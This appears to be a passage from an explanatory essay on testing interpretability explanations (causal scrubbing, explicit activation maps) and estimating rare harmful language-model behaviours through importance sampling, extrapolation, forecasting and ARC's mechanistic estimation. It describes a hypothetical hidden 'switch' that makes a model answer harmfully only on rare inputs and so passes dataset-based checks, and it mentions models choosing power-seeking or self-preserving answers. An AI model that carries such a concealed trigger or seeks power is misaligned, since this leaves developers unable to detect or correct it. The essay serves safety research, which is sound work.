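- applying one step of the explanation to the converted activation gives the network's next converted activation;
- the final answer doesn't change if the explanation calculates everything up to that step and the network continues from the converted result;
- the final answer doesn't change if the explanation replaces only that step.

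They tested this on a small transformer that reads a formula of ten clauses, such as "A or not B", and decides whether all ten can be true together. In their explanation, the first half of the network parses the list of clauses. Exact matching on the whole list would be nearly useless because they had removed duplicate formulas from the dataset. So they computed a standard activation for each possible clause. They ran the network on ten copies of the clause, restricted attention to one copy at a time, and averaged over the ten positions. They could then assemble activations for any list, including one that appears only once in the dataset.

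Converting the activations back into clauses gave the correct clauses in all 80,000 test formulas, ignoring the order of the two terms within a clause. However, replacing the activations with computed ones changed up to 4.2% of the final answers. The explanation of what the activations represent was therefore very accurate, but the computed activations left out something the network sometimes uses.

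The numbers in the map can matter as much as the explanation. The second half of the network contains 34 important neurons, which the explanation treats as active or inactive. An activation above 0.5 counts as active, but Palumbo and colleagues set active neurons to 2 when converting these states back to activations. With this amplification, at most 1.3% of the final answers changed, compared with up to 24.9% without it, although the explanation was the same.

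Checking internal values also exposed an error that was barely visible in the final answers. A simpler account of the 34 neurons changed at most 0.3% of answers but got the neurons' states wrong on up to 31% of formulas, compared with 18% for the more complicated account. Causal scrubbing has no equivalent check.

Continuous values are still a problem because the first two conditions require exact equality. Palumbo and colleagues faced this with a network that uses sines and cosines to add two numbers modulo 113. For one step, they counted two states as equal if they had the same effect on the rest of the calculation, and found no failures. When they rounded to one decimal place instead, the bound on failures was 100%. They acknowledge that grouping states by their later effects removes irrelevant variation but weakens the check on the network's internal behaviour.

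Each condition is still an average over inputs. The figure for the clause test is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/n when n inputs produce no failures. For 80,000 formulas, the bound is about one in 27,000, so the perfect result doesn't rule out an explanation that fails on every formula with a property that only one in 30,000 formulas has.

### The reciprocal example

Explicit maps can distinguish some explanations that score the same under matched swaps. In an example that Palumbo and colleagues take from *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a node holds 1/x, where x is always positive, but the hypothesis is that it holds x. Two inputs have the same x exactly when they have the same 1/x, so both descriptions allow the same swaps and get a perfect score. Interchange interventions can't distinguish them either.

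A linear map can, because no straight line converts 1/x into x at more than two points. Suppose x can be 1, 2 or 4, so that the node holds 1, 0.5 or 0.25. The line that gives the right answer for the first two values is

x = 3 − 2 × (node's activation)

When x is 4, this gives 2.5. The false description therefore fails, while the true one needs no conversion at all.

The result depends on allowing only linear maps. If the map can be any function, it can calculate the reciprocal, and both descriptions pass again. Palumbo and colleagues reply that an analyst would prefer to keep such calculations in the explanation, where others can see them. That is reasonable, but networks don't have to store quantities linearly, so a linear test can reject a correct description of what a node represents.

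Rarity also limits this test. If x were always 1 or 2 in the dataset, a straight line would fit perfectly. If x were 4 on one input in 10,000, this false description would fail on only 0.01% of inputs, and a researcher could easily miss the error without looking at that value separately.

### Fitting a formula to rare values

A computed activation needs no matching input, but the formula or map behind it usually comes from data. If a rare input helps determine its own prediction, the test can become a self-swap again. For a straight-line fit, statisticians call the weight of an input's own activation in its prediction its leverage:

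leverage = 1/N + (p − mean of p)² / Σ(pᵢ − mean of p)²

When only one input has a yes-or-no property, the fitted line passes exactly through that input's activation, so the input has a leverage of 1 and a residual of zero. The computed activation is therefore the same as the original, and the test changes it only by adding another input's residual. For such a property, a formula fitted to the data has almost no advantage over causal scrubbing.

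For a continuous property, common inputs can provide information about rare ones. In the earlier example, with 999 inputs evenly spread between 0 and 0.5 and one at 0.9, the isolated input has a leverage of only 0.02, so the others contribute 98% of the weight in its prediction. Comparing that prediction with the input's actual activation is therefore a real test. Leaving the input out of the fit would make the test fully independent.

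But this prediction assumes the line stays straight from 0.5 to 0.9, where there are no other inputs to check it against. If performance falls, the node may not represent the property, or may represent it along a curve. A more flexible formula could fit the curve, but it would depend more on the isolated input.

Knowing how a component works can justify a formula better than fitting a line can. Head 0.0's output should be a straight-line function of p because attention takes an average, and this reasoning applies equally to rare and common values of p. It still depends on assumptions about where the head attends, which Redwood found were only approximately right. When the current token is an opening parenthesis, the attention depends on position and string length but not on which parentheses come later, so having 36 opening parentheses in the string shouldn't change it. A researcher can check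 this by running the head on a constructed string and comparing its output with the formula.

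## Behaviour that appears only on rare inputs

The shortage of suitable inputs matters most for safety when a model behaves badly on those inputs. Developers usually test language models on hundreds or thousands of queries, but deployed models answer billions a day. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) points out that at that scale, users may encounter a one-in-a-million behaviour thousands of times daily. Rare inputs can also become common if the model's users or their habits change.

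Redwood Research hoped that its work would eventually help with relaxed adversarial training, in which developers try to train bad behaviour out of a model without first finding an input that causes it. Developers would need a mechanical way to judge arguments that a model's internals imply failures that random sampling rarely finds. Redwood suggested that improved versions of causal scrubbing might judge these arguments without a human having to understand them.

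### A switch that stays off

The existing version of the test can give a perfect score to an explanation that misses a failure seen only on rare inputs. Suppose a model has a component that is off on ordinary inputs and makes the model give a harmful answer when it is on. If no input in the dataset turns it on, resampling only replaces "off" with "off", and the hypothesis that the component is unimportant recovers 100% of the loss. That hypothesis is correct for this dataset but wrong as a description of the model. A researcher could also leave the component out of the model's graph, because the graph only has to match the model's results on inputs in the dataset.

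Adding one example doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one input in 100,000 turns the switch on, a harmful answer has a loss of 10 on any input, and every other answer has a loss of 0.2. After free swaps, the switch is still on in one run in 100,000 on average, but usually for a different reference input. The expected loss is therefore unchanged, and the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss however many runs the researcher does. Comparing losses on individual inputs would expose the error, because the loss on the input that turns the switch on falls from 10 to about 0.2.

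Knowing how often a model misbehaves is different from knowing why. Two proposed triggers might each occur in one prompt in a million, so measuring how often the model misbehaves couldn't show which explanation is right. A researcher might also know which phrase causes a failure but not how often people will type it. Causal scrubbing tests explanations, within the limits of its dataset. Other methods estimate frequencies, and some can do so without a single example of the behaviour.

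### Probabilities too small to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared several such methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton used eight types of random input, such as hexadecimal strings and sequences of Spanish tokens. For each model and input type, they chose 256 tokens, each of which the model outputs on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 inputs.

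The true probabilities were measured by running each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion), and each method was then allowed only 2¹⁶ runs (65,536). With that budget, ordinary sampling has about a 6% chance of producing a one-in-a-million output at least once.

Importance sampling deliberately draws inputs that are more likely to produce the output, then corrects for having done so. If an input has probability p(x) originally and q(x) under the new distribution, each success counts as p(x)/q(x). For example, suppose 200 of 10,000 draws produce the output, and each of those inputs is 100,000 times more likely under the new distribution than under the original. The estimate is then

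200/10,000 × 1/100,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁷

Wu and Hilton tried two ways of finding inputs that produce the rare behaviour. One adjusts the probability of each token separately, according to how much that token tends to raise the target's score, and it worked better on smaller models. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can find tokens that only work in combination, and it worked better on larger models.

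Their main alternative extrapolates from activations and doesn't need any input that produces the output:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activation just before the output is computed.
2. Split each activation into two parts that are uncorrelated across the inputs.
3. Combine every first part with every second part to make n² artificial activations.
4. Calculate what share of these would produce the target token.

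Pairing the two parts across 65,536 runs gives about 4.3 billion combinations. Causal scrubbing also mixes activations from different inputs, but it does so to test whether the mixing does damage, whereas extrapolation assumes that the two parts are independent. If they tend to reach extreme values together, the estimate can be far too low.

Both kinds of importance sampling beat this method, which beat a simpler one that fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. But importance sampling fails if the search finds no successful input. In an extreme example from Wu and Hilton, a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate as 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

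Importance sampling can also help test explanations, because the inputs it finds are possible donors for matched swaps. The researcher would still have to check that these inputs share the claimed property, since the search selects them only by the model's output. Extrapolation can't supply donors because it produces a probability but no new inputs.

The tests had two main limits. The tokens in each input were drawn independently, unlike in real text. The behaviour was also always a single output token, while the harmful behaviour that concerns developers may involve a long answer or a series of actions.

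### Which errors matter

The ranking of the methods depends partly on how researchers score them. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, Wu and Hilton's penalty is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero would have an infinite penalty, so each method's estimates were first adjusted using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know outside an experiment.

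*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a penalty that stays finite when the estimate is zero. Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, while extrapolation tended to overestimate, especially for those tokens.

They also introduced a method that breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. If each of nine steps has a probability of one in ten given the one before, all nine steps together have a probability of one in a billion. The method uses artificial activations drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones. At each step, it keeps the activations closest to producing the target token, then varies them to explore further.

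When overestimates and underestimates are about equally bad, this method beat extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates are much worse, extrapolation could do better because it usually overestimates. Parulekar and Liu suggest that a developer worried about catastrophes might prefer this bias, but it would be a drawback where false alarms matter. Their own method can still miss rare behaviour if the tails of the fitted distribution have the wrong shape.

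Other recent work studies outputs that are rare because the model's answers to a fixed prompt are sampled at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples 1,000 answers per query from a version of the model altered to give harmful answers more often, then corrects for the alteration. The resulting estimates had much lower error than ordinary sampling, particularly for rarer behaviour. The main danger, according to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), is that the altered model may seldom produce some of the original model's failures. The few examples that appear then get very large weights, and the estimate can become unstable or collapse. These methods measure how risky a known prompt is, so they don't help find an unknown prompt that triggers the behaviour.

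### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of queries to predict the worst results from a much larger one. It measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour being studied. This probability is useful even if no sampled answer shows the behaviour, because a query with a probability of 1% is more worrying than one with a probability of one in a billion.

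They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of how rare such scores are. Extending the line predicts the highest probability in a larger set. Suppose −ln p halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

| Rarity of the query | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 16 | 0.00001% |
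| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 4 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2 | 13.5% |

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write queries asking how to make 19 dangerous substances. They measured how likely four models were to give one specific harmful answer to each query. They then used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

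The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were large. Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 queries were within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

They also tested whether different system prompts (the standing instructions developers give a model) would lead the model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05. It rose to 0.14 on questions where no prompt in the small set had pushed the probability above 50%, which is where developers most need a forecast. The simpler method had an error of 0.18 on these questions.

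This is good evidence that risk can grow predictably with the number of queries. But the forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution, and that the riskiest queries in the small set resemble the even riskier ones in the larger set. The switch would violate the second assumption. If one query in a million turns it on, a test of 1,000 queries has only a 0.1% chance of including one, while a deployment with a million queries has a 63% chance. The ten highest scores in the test may therefore be unrelated to the switch. The method also uses only the model's outputs and their probabilities, so even an accurate forecast wouldn't identify the mechanism responsible.

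### Reasoning from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, wants to estimate such probabilities from a network's weights and an explanation of its structure. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, published in 2025, illustrates the idea with an output that counts as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each has a probability of one in a million. If the structure of the network shows that they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

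10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

About three million runs are enough for a rough estimate of the three separate probabilities, whereas observing the combination directly would take about 10¹⁸.

However, this answer depends on the three conditions being independent. Suppose an overlooked mechanism makes all three hold together once in a billion runs. The true probability is then a billion times the estimate, but three million runs have only a 0.3% chance of revealing the mistake. This approach uses an explanation to estimate how often a behaviour occurs, but if nobody can check the estimate, it gives little evidence that the explanation is right.

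ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the network's structure and doesn't assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. ARC has no formal definition but gives an example. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, and the available explanation suggests an average output of zero. A researcher tests 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, or about 0.0001 for 20-bit inputs, because the explanation gives no reason to expect the same result elsewhere.

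This caution would be useful for a model with a switch, since good behaviour on tested inputs wouldn't count as evidence about untested inputs. ARC conjectures that, with a suitable explanation, mechanistic estimates can always be at least as accurate as random sampling for about the same amount of computation. The explanation could be as large as the network and impossible for a human to understand.

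An obvious way to cheat is to write the correct probability into the explanation, so ARC requires the same explanation to be accurate on many related questions. Causal scrubbing has a similar loophole, since a hypothesis can claim that every node represents the entire input. ARC's accuracy requirement is also an average over questions, so an explanation could meet it and still be badly wrong about a rare one.

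ARC hopes to build the explanation during training, by recording each structure as it forms in the weights. It doesn't require the estimation method to verify the explanation, so if the recording missed the switch, the estimate could be far too low without any warning.

### Results on random networks

ARC has shown that the approach works on some networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. MLPs are simple networks in which each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed function to them.

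A single weighted sum shows how we can estimate a probability from weights alone, without running the unit on any input. Suppose the unit adds 0.6 times one input to 0.8 times another, and the inputs are independent and follow the standard bell curve. The sum follows the same curve because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so the probability that it exceeds 5 is about three in ten million.

Later layers are harder because the fixed functions distort the bell curve. The method tracks each layer's averages, how its activations vary together, and higher-order statistics that describe departures from the bell curve. It uses the weights to update these from one layer to the next, up to the output.

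To test the method on rare events, Wu and colleagues estimated how often values in the last hidden layer of a network would exceed 3. The networks had four hidden layers of 256 units each, and the method used about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary runs. For probabilities of about two in a million, which is 100 times smaller than 1/5,695, its typical error was under 30% of the true value. Ordinary sampling would have a typical error of about ten times the true value, worse than always guessing zero. The new method continued to beat the alternatives until the probabilities fell to about two in 100 million.

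The methods work less well on deeper networks, even random ones. When estimating average outputs rather than rare events, the best versions were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling on networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient with four. With eight, the versions that tracked the most statistics did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current software often takes longer to run than sampling.

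### The gap to trained models

Training can also make particular combinations of activations important that would hardly matter in a random network. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that the method would need additional information to identify these combinations. The paper compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and ARC expects the next step, to trained networks, to be much harder. In 2025, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with two layers of weights, only the second of which was trained.

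*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that the group doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of how to identify structure and use it in an estimate. ARC has also spent little time on realistic inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot. Its existing results mostly concern inputs with a simple mathematical distribution.

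The results are therefore far from an estimate of how often a large language model would do something dangerous. ARC's executive director writes in *returning to arc* that it isn't yet possible to analyse the mechanism of a model such as GPT-5.6 and predict how often it will solve simple, randomly generated maths problems. The only option is to run the model and count its correct answers. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI that is superhuman across most fields makes its researchers' work obsolete.
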